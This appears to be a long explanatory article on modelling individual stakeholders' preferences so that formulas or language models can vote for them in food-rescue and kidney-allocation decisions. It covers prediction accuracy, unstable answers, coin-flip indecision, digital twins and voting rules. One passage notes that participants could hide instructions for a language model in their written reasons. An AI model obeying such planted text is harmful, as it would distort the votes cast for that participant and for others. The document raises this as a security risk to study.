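A model's accuracy depends heavily on how hard the test questions are. If half the questions pair a charity with one that is worse on nearly every factor, a model that gets those right and guesses at random on the rest will score about 75%.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose a volunteer cares mostly about driving time when the food is bread, but wants meat to go to the poorest neighbourhoods. She never mentions this distinction, so the researchers fit one formula to all her answers. Most of the questions concerned bread, so the formula gives driving a large weight and poverty a small one. Its results on 50 new questions might look like this:

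| Questions | Number | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 35 | 31 (89%) |
| Meat, with the nearer charity in the poorer neighbourhood | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Meat, with the nearer charity in the richer neighbourhood | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| All | 50 | 40 (80%) |

When a meat donation could go either to a richer place nearby or to a poor neighbourhood farther away, the model almost always wrongly picks the richer place. Another volunteer's model could also score 80% with ten scattered errors, some sending food too far and some not far enough. Those errors would largely even out over a year, while the first volunteer's model would keep voting against something she cares about.

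A small test could easily miss the problem. A first session in Pittsburgh left about six held-out answers for testing, and with six there is a 40% chance that none involves a troublesome meat question.

A model can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. Someone choosing between kidney patients may care whether a patient has any children to support, but not how many. A weighted sum will add a bonus for each child. If patients are equally likely to have zero, one or two children, only two in nine random pairs will compare a patient with one child to a patient with two, and the extra bonus changes the prediction in those pairs only when the other factors are nearly balanced. The model will score well, but it will sometimes rank a patient with two children above a patient with one for a reason the person rejects.

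Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that follow people's reasoning more closely. Their program learns a rule for each factor, such as ignoring it or counting only whether it passes a threshold. It then combines the results, for example with a weighted sum or by counting how many factors favour each patient. On kidney decisions, these models predicted choices at least as well as earlier kinds of model. If two models work differently but predict equally well, we can't tell from their accuracy which one describes the person.

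### Whether people give the same answer twice

Measuring a model's accuracy against a person's answers assumes that each answer is a reliable guide to what the person thinks. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people some of the same questions repeatedly. Participants recruited online took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the factors shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of the six to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. They analysed 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding anyone who gave fewer than 300 answers.

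On the obvious pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three difficult pairs in the second study, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair consistently. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of such changes at about 10% to 18% for controversial pairs. Individuals varied widely, and some split their answers evenly between the two patients.

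Two answers to the same question differ more often than these percentages suggest. If someone picks patient A nine times in ten, two of their answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For the difficult pairs in the second study, the reported averages and spread imply that a person's two answers would differ roughly 17% to 20% of the time. The rate can be higher outside moral questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons.

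Haste does not seem to cause the reversals. Answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. The number of factors to weigh doesn't explain much either, since people answered one obvious pair consistently even though it differed on all five factors, as the difficult pairs did. The best predictor was the gap between the two patients' scores under a weighted sum fitted to each person's answers. People switched more often when the gap was small (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). This is partly circular, because alternating between two patients also pulls their fitted scores together.

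In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues removed the circularity by calculating the scores only from other questions. People still switched their answers more often on close calls. The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

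When a person's answers change between sessions, the models fitted to them change too. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. Their models were about 90% accurate, but two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs. Limited data explains part of the disagreement, because even models of simulated people who applied a fixed rule without error agreed only 88% to 89% of the time across sessions. Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but random mistakes would also produce a gap, since the simulated people made none.

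None of these participants had anything at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, and so might people at a food charity who make similar choices every week.

### How 20 people explained their choices

The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* may help explain these figures. Between January and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public online. Thirteen were women, the average age was 38, and most leaned liberal. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys, discussed which factors should count, and then thought aloud through three comparisons.

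The researchers tailored the first comparison to each person. Everyone saw the same second and third comparisons, which came from Boerstler and colleagues' set of difficult pairs. The interview version also listed past serious crimes.

| Factor | Second: patient A | Second: patient B | Third: patient A | Third: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
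| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |

Fourteen of the 20 participants gave patient A the kidney in the second comparison, and 12 did in the third. Most began by discarding factors, usually starting with working hours, which they considered irrelevant. One participant dismissed the two-year difference in waiting time as too small and treated one dependent and two as equal, reasoning that a child losing a parent is terrible either way. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed a factor. Several counted waiting time only from about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

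People then combined the remaining factors in different ways. Eight decided at least one difficult case on a single prominent factor, and four added up points. In the third comparison, one person chose patient B because B was expected to live longer, while another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose patient A because A had waited longer.

People could also care about the same factor for different reasons. Some took past drinking as a sign of whether a patient would look after the new kidney, and others as grounds for blame. A single weight on drinking can't separate these views, although they would lead to different decisions about a patient who has since stopped.

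During the interview, four people changed their minds about whether a factor mattered. One said working hours should not count, then used them in the second comparison as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information that might have changed their decision. A person who guesses the missing information differently each time will give different answers even if their values stay the same.

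These accounts conflict with several assumptions behind a weighted sum:

| Assumption | What some participants did |
|---|---|
| Each extra unit of a factor counts the same | Counted waiting time only from about five years |
| Only the difference between the options matters | Saw one dependent against two as a tie, but not none against one |
| A factor's importance doesn't depend on the others | Counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young |
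| The weights stay fixed | Changed their minds while explaining a choice |
| Everyone combines factors in the same way | Decided on one factor, or counted points |

Adding steps or curves to the formula could deal with the first two problems, but the others would need a different kind of model or further conversation. The study doesn't show how much these problems harm predictions, because the researchers did not fit models to these 20 people, who answered only three comparisons each. When the researchers described five decision strategies, many participants said that weighing and adding up factors came closest to their own, though they couldn't give exact weights.

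Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Some hoped a program would be less swayed by personal biases, such as a parent's inclination to favour patients with children. One liked the idea of not feeling guilty about the result. Others feared errors, bias against marginalised groups or a loss of empathy, and several wanted a human to make the final decision. One participant objected that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. Held-out accuracy can't fully answer that objection, because it measures only whether the model and the person make the same choices, not whether they do so for the same reasons.

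### When people would rather not choose

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much indecision forced choices conceal by asking two groups recruited online 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin.

People who could choose a coin flip, which gave both patients an equal chance, did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%). On one question, people who had to pick a patient favoured one over the other by 54 to 6. When the coin flip was available, 35 people chose it and the rest split 22 to 5. The forced answers to this question looked nearly unanimous, even though most people who had the coin option chose it.

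McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most would rather have flipped a coin. A model built from the forced answers would treat this as a strong preference and turn down the heavier drinker every time. Similarly, a pantry one minute further away than its neighbour could lose every donation to it, even if the people on the panel would happily alternate between the two.

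Researchers can't correct forced answers afterwards by assuming that undecided people chose at random. Across all 15 questions, the more popular patient received 83% of the forced votes. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient received 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if flips are excluded. The forced result lies in between, as if about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin had chosen the more popular patient. McElfresh and colleagues' statistical test rejects both ways of counting the flips, though it appears to treat a person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

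A second study, with 132 people in each group, looked at why people are undecided. The most familiar explanation is that the options seem about equally good. One of the models expresses this as

P(undecided) = e^λ ÷ (e^λ + e^*d* + e^−*d*)

where *d* is the difference in utility and λ is the person's tendency not to choose. With λ = 1, the chance of an undecided answer is 58% when the options are equal and 27% when they differ by 2. Other models made people undecided when both options were good, when both were bad, when the options were very different, or when each was better in some respect.

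Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the equal-options model fitted 29 best, and the model in which both options are good fitted 22 best. A neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, was best for another 30. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, so any one person's classification is uncertain. Still, the variety suggests that an undecided answer doesn't always mean a tie. Larger models also make errors with indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that further training made language models express indecision more often, but they still made errors about when it was appropriate.

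### Whether a simple model corrects mistakes

One defence of simple models is that they improve on the answers they come from. People sometimes misread the screen, or answer badly because they are tired or upset. A formula based on dozens of answers averages out these errors and applies the person's trade-offs consistently. If this is right, many disagreements between a person and their model come from the person's mistakes.

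The repeated questions lend this some support. Suppose a volunteer picks pantry A over pantry B 86% of the time. A model that always picks A will match 86% of her answers, but her own earlier answer will match a later one only 76% of the time. Studies of chatbot ratings also contain many careless answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one person scored a reply that merely repeated the question as 47 one time and 1 another. Only one of the repeated ratings that the paper classified, about 2%, reflected a genuine preference that had changed.

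But if a model's errors come only from such lapses, they should scatter in both directions and should not become more common with time. The volunteer who wanted meat to go to poor neighbourhoods shows how a model's errors can lean in one direction. Keswani and colleagues found that errors can also increase with time. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants, and they grew from session to session. Noise alone would make these participants hard to predict, but it would not make the errors grow.

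Some participants in that study came to rely on fewer factors. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or grown bored. A model should follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by boredom, but the choices look the same in either case.

Forced choices pose a different problem for the defence. If the researchers had repeated the question that split 54 to 6, they might well have got almost the same result. A model that reproduced these consistent answers would be highly accurate but would still misrepresent everyone who wanted to flip a coin.

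The defence is therefore reasonable for scattered errors on close calls, but poor for errors that all point the same way. An organisation can tell the two apart only by going back to the person, whose answers can also mislead. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same failure among people who judge AI outputs. A participant who is told they chose an option may defend it even if they had rejected it.

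### A checking routine

The following routine suits a panel like the one in Pittsburgh and takes one extra session, plus a short set of repeated questions a few days later.

1. Set aside 50 new comparisons that resemble real donations. Add about ten trade-offs of each kind that worries the organisation, such as meat for a distant, poor neighbourhood, and score these separately. Also check whether the model predicts better than a one-factor rule such as "always pick the nearest".

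2. Repeat at least ten of the questions a few days later, with the sides swapped and the factors in a different order. How often people repeat their answers limits how accurate any model can be. If someone's preferences are stable apart from random slips, the limits on the same kind of question are:

   | Same answer on repeat | Highest accuracy to expect |
   |---|---|
   | 90% | 95% |
   | 80% | 89% |
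   | 70% | 82% |
   | 60% | 72% |

   Ten repeats are too few to judge one person, but 20 people together provide 200.

3. Let people answer "unsure" here too, and ask for the reason: the options are about equal, both deserve the food, a fact is missing, or the person doesn't want to decide. Leave these answers out of the accuracy score. If the person says the options are about equal, the model should give them similar utilities. If several people say the same fact is missing, consider adding it as a factor.

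4. Review the disagreements. Show the person each of these questions again, mixed with some on which they and the model agreed, and hide both the earlier answer and the model's. This guards against choice blindness. Reveal both only after the person has chosen and given a reason. If the person now sides with the model, the earlier answer was probably a slip. If they stand by it, look for what the errors have in common and change the model. If they say they have changed their mind, collect new answers and refit.

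5. Don't let a model vote if it matches fewer than 35 of 50 answers, or 70%. No study establishes the right cut-off, but this one rarely misfires. A model that guesses would pass about once in 300 tries, and a model that is truly right 80% of the time would fail about 3% of the time. With a cut-off of 76%, the same good model would fail 19% of the time. At 412 Food Rescue, the 70% rule would have stopped the least accurate learned model but let through the same volunteer's written rule.

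Researchers should also hold a model back from voting, whatever its score, if the review finds that it always errs in the same direction and the person rejects that error. The bread-and-meat model easily passes the 70% test, but it should not vote until the researchers have fitted a separate formula for each kind of food.

When a model fails, the researchers should try a written rule or collect more answers before giving up on it. If it still fails, the person's votes can pass to the rest of their group. Several failures in the same group call for a different response, because the list of factors probably lacks something these people care about, and removing their models would silence the group on that point.

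A gentler alternative to a cut-off is to give consistent people more weight. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects judgments about how robots should behave, weights each participant by the consistency of their answers when it combines them. But Keswani and colleagues found that people whose models spread importance over more factors gave less stable answers, so for moral decisions this weighting would tend to favor people who look at only one factor, such as the length of the drive.

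A model that passes still needs rechecking. The kidney studies lasted two weeks at most, so they can't show how far people's preferences diverge from their models over a year. Having each person answer twenty new comparisons and ten old ones every six months would help the organisation detect this early. Anyone whose job or circumstances have changed should answer them sooner.

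## Using a language model to predict a person's choices

Every personal model described so far scores options on a fixed list of factors. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works on text, so it doesn't need such a list. Given forty of a volunteer's past answers and her reasons for them, it could predict which of two new charities she would choose. That prediction would serve as her vote, as a formula's ranking does in the earlier models.

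The simplest method is to put information about the person in the prompt, the text that the language model processes before it answers. The prompt can contain the person's past choices and reasons, or only a description of the person. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), the prompt contains a voter's biography and a policy proposal, and the model answers yes or no and gives a reason. The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which changes some of its internal numbers by training it further on examples of people's choices.

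People often say things that a language model could use but a formula can't. The volunteer who wanted meat to go to poor neighbourhoods could explain this in one sentence, but the formula fitted to her answers missed it. A language model could also consider a fact that nobody listed as a factor, such as a shelter having no kitchen, or handle a new kind of option. If 412 Food Rescue began supplying a public fridge where nobody counts the users, a weighted sum would have no number for size, but a language model could work from a description.

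*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes that language models represent shareholders, cites some evidence for this last advantage. In a 2023 experiment by Small and colleagues, language models used people's earlier votes on policy statements to accurately predict their votes on statements they had not yet seen.

### The test in the heart transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues compared language models directly with fitted formulas. After the program had fitted a formula for each of their 26 volunteers, each volunteer answered ten more comparisons as a test. Volunteers could also type reasons for their choices during the fitting stage, and 13 did so at least once. The researchers tried three methods on these 13 people:

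- The basic method supplies the person's earlier comparisons, choices and reasons, and asks for the next choice. To spare the language model the arithmetic, the prompt states which option is better on each measure and by how much.
- The heuristic method adds the person's fitted weights and the formula's own prediction. The prompt tells the language model to follow the formula when the gap in utility is large, but to overrule it if the person's reasons suggest something a weighted sum can't express, such as a threshold.
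- The gated method uses the formula alone when the gap in utility exceeds 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the heuristic method for closer calls.

The formula alone predicted 82.3% of these people's test answers. The three methods, each run with three different language models, scored as follows:

| Method | With gpt-5.4-mini | With Mistral 7B | With gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
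| Heuristic | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Gated | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

No combination beat the formula, which correctly predicted 107 of the 130 answers (ten from each of 13 people). The best language-model method predicted 103, a gap small enough that it could be luck. Suppose the two methods differed on 20 questions, with the formula right on 12 and the language model right on 8. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. At that rate of disagreement, a study would need about 1,300 answers, or 130 people, to reliably detect a true gap of 3 percentage points. The basic method with gpt-5.4-mini was 23 answers behind the formula, which is probably too many to be luck.

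The conditions also favoured the formula. The program had chosen most of its questions to estimate the weights of a weighted sum, and a person who typed a single reason counted as having explained their choices. At least two of the three language models were small. A larger model given a full interview might do better.

The gated results are more informative than the overall ranking. The gated method departs from the formula only on close calls, so its whole shortfall of 6 to 10 answers comes from those cases. People contradict themselves most often on close calls, so there may have been little left to predict, even though written reasons might have been expected to help most there.

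### Brazilian policy proposals

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each piece of legislation according to that citizen's preferences. A more modest version, called augmented democracy, lets people use software agents to express views on individual policies instead of choosing a whole party programme.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict a person's choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from a list of 67 in Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes, making 8,719 choices, or about 33 each. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants, using each person's choices and a short profile with details such as age, sex, education, location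 and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices, but did not cast votes in any real decision.

The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, correctly predicted 76.7% of these choices, and the next three about 70%. Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing participants always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain their accuracy.

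These models, though, had access only to the profiles of the people they were tested on, not to any of their choices, so they are not personal models in the sense used here. The 76.7% figure therefore measures how well a model trained on other people predicts the choices of, say, a young left-wing graduate from Rio. Two people with identical profiles would get identical predictions.

The results for the whole population look better. Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They compared the win rates among a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, with those among all 267, and found an R² (squared correlation) of about 30%. They then fine-tuned a model on the same 13 people, used it to predict the choices of roughly 50 others from their profiles, and added the predictions to the sample. This raised R² to about 75%. With a 25%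 sample, adding predictions raised R² by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Predicting further choices for people already in the sample improved the population estimate even more. Gudiño and colleagues suspect this is because the model could draw on those people's own choices as well as their profiles. This set-up comes closest to a personal model, but the published result is again an estimate for the whole population.

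The same study, with the same main figures, is the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Gudiño-Rosero states that an agent must represent a citizen's preferences accurately enough before it can extend that citizen's participation. The 2024 paper concludes that language models are not ready for use in a full system of this kind.

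### Why a good estimate for the group is not enough

A program can correctly predict how many people in a group will make each choice while being wrong about many of the individuals, because individual errors cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers would send a delivery to a nearby pantry and 40 would send it to a poorer one. A program that randomly marks 60 volunteers "nearby" and the rest "poorer" gets the totals right. But on average it predicts only 52 of the 100 volunteers' choices correctly, little better than tossing a coin.

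If only the total decides where the food goes, it might not seem to matter who gets which prediction. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) give this view some support in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for people in groups of three to five that were trying to agree on a statement about a political question. They define good representatives as ones with which the procedure leads to outcomes that are equally good for the participants, so the models need not copy everything a person would say.

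But Jarrett and colleagues also judge representatives by their worst result across a range of decision procedures, and the random program would fail that test. In Pittsburgh, each staff member's model had about 15 votes and each volunteer's had about 3. Swapping the predictions for a staff member and a volunteer can therefore reverse the decision, even though the number of people on each side stays the same. With only three staff models, errors are also unlikely to cancel out.

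A group estimate is useful for questions about the group, such as whether most volunteers would accept longer drives. A personal model must also be one its owner can recognise and correct, and an average represents people with unusual views least well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. In its tests, language models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires, and in many set-ups these predictions stayed close to the model's predictions for people in general.

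### The strongest results for and against

The best case for language models is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, and answered the questions again two weeks later. The language model had to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing those answers.

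| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With both sources, the predictions closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Demographics alone added almost nothing. This is strong evidence that a language model can pick up views particular to a person, at least on subjects such as politics, religion and family.

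Park and colleagues also found that decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 72.6% without a language model, so the language model's advantage was that it needed no such training data. A panel like Pittsburgh's does collect everyone's answers to the same kind of question, but from about twenty people rather than a thousand. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in five economic games, in which people chose how to share or risk real money. Those games resemble dividing up food more than a question about religion does, although the players had their own money at stake.

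The best evidence against this approach comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built "digital twins", language models prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer, so a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Random answers averaged 0.629. A language model averaged 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with only demographics, and 0.748 with all the person's answers, so the hundreds of answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

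The twins distinguished between people better when given all of a person's answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with all the answers, which is still weak. Using other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not clearly improve the results.

Peng and colleagues also found signs of stereotyping. On average, the full twins' answers were 13% of the scale away from those of twins built from demographics alone, but 25% away from those of the actual people. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and all six of the Brazilian models did better for graduates. The clients of a food charity, who have no models at present, would probably get the least accurate ones. Twins also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than the people they copied, so nobody should use a twin to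 find out whether a stakeholder wants a decision automated.

The two studies measure accuracy differently, which explains some of the contrast. They also differ in how similar the predicted answers were to the information the model had. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but they still predicted general attitudes from a long account of a person's life and attitudes. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to unfamiliar material. For routine donations, a personal model predicts the same kind of answers it learned from, and a formula already does this well. A language model has the most to offer when a new kind of option appears, but that situation looks more like the conditions in which the twins did badly.

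### What the person can no longer check

Participants in Pittsburgh could look at a graph of their weights and object to one of them. A language model has billions of internal numbers, none of which stands for poverty or driving time. It can write a reason for each prediction, but the reason may not describe how it reached that prediction. Gudiño and colleagues say they don't thoroughly understand why their models chose one proposal over another. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tries to provide some of the information a formula shows by specifying which survey answers enter a prediction and in which direction they push it.

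Details that should be irrelevant can also change the predicted vote. When Gudiño and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, the vote predicted from the same biography could depend on whether the prompt asked for a delegate, who follows the voter's wishes, or a trustee, who pursues the voter's long-term interests. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence the vote in a way that the voting weights don't show.

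Free text also creates a security problem, because a participant can hide instructions for the language model in their written reasons. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis studies this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in systems that draft consensus statements. The attack would normally distort only the participant's own model, but it could distort other people's models if their reasons were in the same prompt.

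A personal model may also change when its vendor updates the underlying language model. No study appears to have tracked this, but the heart transplant test gives an idea of the scale. Replacing gpt-5.4-mini with gpt-6-luna raised the basic method's accuracy from 64.6% to 73.1%, so at least 11 of the 130 predictions changed although the people and their answers stayed the same. An update could also make predictions worse. Gudiño and colleagues value competition between vendors because it lets people leave a vendor they distrust, but each switch may change how a person's agent votes. An organisation can avoid unannounced changes by running its own fixed copy of an openly available model.

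### A role that leaves the vote with the formula

On present evidence, an organisation like 412 Food Rescue should let the formula or written rule vote and use a language model to find its gaps. The language model could read participants' reasons and suggest missing factors. It could also compare each new case with those reasons and flag any where it disagrees with the formula. The gated results suggest that it should not decide those cases itself. The organisation should put a few of them to the participant each month and use the answers to improve the formula. For a new kind of option, the organisation should ask the panel before any model votes.

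If an organisation still wants a language model to vote on a person's behalf, it should first rerun the test questions with another participant's answers in the prompt. If accuracy hardly falls, the model is predicting a typical stakeholder's choices and should not vote for that person. The prompt should leave out race, age, income and similar details, although an interview may reveal them anyway. The organisation should also present each pair of options in both orders, and repeat the tests whenever the language model or the wording of the prompt changes.

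## Combining the models into one decision

With a working model for each person, the program still has to turn about two dozen rankings into one choice of charity. The Pittsburgh team used the Borda count. It could instead have averaged everybody's weights, compared the charities in pairs by majority vote, or made sure that every group sometimes gets its preferred charity. These rules can pick different charities from the same models.

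### Averaging weights and counting votes

Suppose each charity has a score from 0 to 1 for need and another for nearness. Two people give need a weight of 0.4 and nearness a weight of 0.6. A third person cares only about need, so her weights are 1 and 0. Averaging the three sets of weights gives 0.6 for need and 0.4 for nearness.

| Charity | Need | Nearness | Utility, first two people | Utility, third person | Utility, averaged weights | Borda score |
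|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 4 |

Averaging picks X, which two of the three people rank last. The Borda count picks Z, which those two rank first.

The difference comes from the size of the gaps in utility. For weighted sums, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the utilities. Choosing X over Z lowers utility by 0.16 for each of the first two people and raises it by 0.80 for the third, so X has the higher average utility. The Borda count treats each of these three gaps as two places in a ranking.

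Averaging is the better rule if the third person really sees five times as much at stake. But we can't tell this from the numbers, because their scale is set by a convention, here that each person's weights add up to 1. If the program instead rescaled each person's utilities so that their best charity scored 1 and their worst 0, the totals would be 1 for X, 2.25 for Y and 2 for Z, and Y would win. So any of the three charities can win, depending on how the program combines the models, even if nobody's preferences change.

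Averaging the raw fitted weights would also give more influence to people who rarely contradict themselves, because their weights are larger. The Borda count avoids these problems because rescaling a person's weights doesn't change their ranking.

### The averaging system for self-driving cars

In their 2018 study, Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everybody's weights to build a single summary model for the car. The car would only have to find the option with the highest utility under that model.

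Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the whole mix of rankings in the population. No convenient formula describes that mix, so Noothigattu and colleagues matched utilities instead. In their model, each person's utility for an option *x* follows a bell curve centred on that person's weighted sum. The average over everyone follows a narrower bell curve, centred on the value that the averaged weights β̄ give. They then looked for the single set of weights β whose curve comes closest to this one, using a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The mismatch works out as

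a constant + (β̄·*x* − β·*x*)²

which is smallest, for every possible option, when β equals β̄.

They also proved that the choice of voting rule no longer matters once there is only one model. The single model produces random rankings, which the program can treat as the votes of a population. If option *a* has a higher utility than *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The option with the highest utility is then a winner under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot. These rules include the Borda count, counting first choices, and most other familiar rules.

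But the theorem applies only after the averaging, which can itself change the outcome. In the example above, the averaged weights put X first, and all these rules would pick X, but the Borda count applied to the three original people picks Z.

How often the averaged model and a vote pick different winners depends on how people disagree. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda count on 3,000 simulated dilemmas, using the Moral Machine models. The two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. With simulated voters and five options, agreement rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew.

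These figures probably overstate how closely averaging would match the Pittsburgh procedure. The Borda count in the test used random rankings drawn from people's models, so someone with nearly equal utilities for two options ranked each above the other almost equally often. Strength of preference therefore affected the Borda count as well as the averaging. The simulated voters' weights were also scattered around one common average, with no opposing groups. Kahng and colleagues warn that summarising the models may significantly reduce accuracy, and a panel of 23 does not need to accept that loss.

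### When the Borda count overrules a majority

Now suppose five people vote on the three charities. Three rank them Z, Y, X and two rank them Y, X, Z.

| Charity | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Z | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The Borda count picks Y, although three of the five people put Z first and so would choose it over either X or Y in a head-to-head contest.

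Many well-known rules would choose Z. They belong to a family that Kahng and colleagues call pairwise-majority consistent. If majorities prefer Z to Y, Z to X and Y to X, every rule in this family must rank them Z, Y, X. The family includes the Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze rules, which differ mainly in what they do when majority preferences form a cycle.

Most people want Z, but two think it is the worst choice available, while everyone ranks Y first or second. Y seems safer for a service that depends on volunteers' goodwill, but the votes can't prove that. Kahng and colleagues note that many impossibility results show no voting rule is perfect, and that many of the standard tests for voting rules don't apply to food rescue or self-driving cars. They looked for a criterion that suits virtual voters.

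### Which rules survive wrong predictions

The models that supply the votes sometimes predict people's rankings incorrectly, so Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They call this property robustness.

They assume that each person has a true ranking and that the model's prediction is a random distortion of it. The chance of a particular prediction is

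P(predicted ranking) = φ^*d* ÷ *Z*

where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional pair in the wrong order makes a prediction φ times as likely. With three charities and φ = 0.5, the model gets the whole ranking right 38% of the time and completely backwards 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. They normally use it for many people's noisy views of one correct ranking, but here every person has a correct ranking of their own.

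The noise level, φ, must be estimated from the models' accuracy on pairs, which was about 90% in Pittsburgh. Under the Mallows model, two charities that are adjacent in the true ranking appear in the right order with probability 1 ÷ (1 + φ). Setting this to 90% gives φ = 0.11, but that implies the models almost never misorder charities 30 places apart, which is too optimistic. Kahng and colleagues therefore treat 90% as the accuracy when comparing the top charity with the one in position κ, and prove results for any κ. If κ is 10, φ is about 0.71, and the models order adjacent charities correctly only 58% of the time.

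If two charities' average true Borda scores per voter differ by enough, the chance that the predicted votes reverse their order shrinks exponentially as voters are added. The required difference grows only slightly faster than κ.

The proof starts with a bound on how far one charity is likely to move in a single predicted ranking. The chance that it moves *s* or more places in a given direction is at most φ^*s* ÷ (1 − φ). To shift the charity's average score by *s*, the errors in all *n* voters' predicted rankings must add up to *n* × *s* places. Kahng and colleagues multiply the small probabilities for the individual voters and sum the results over all the ways of dividing the error among them, and the total still shrinks exponentially. If two charities' averages are 2*s* apart, they can swap only if at least one of them moves by *s*.

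Kahng and colleagues construct a case in which a clear majority flips. In an election with 100 voters and ten charities, sixty voters rank charity P first and Q second. The other forty rank Q first and P last, so P beats Q by 60 to 40.

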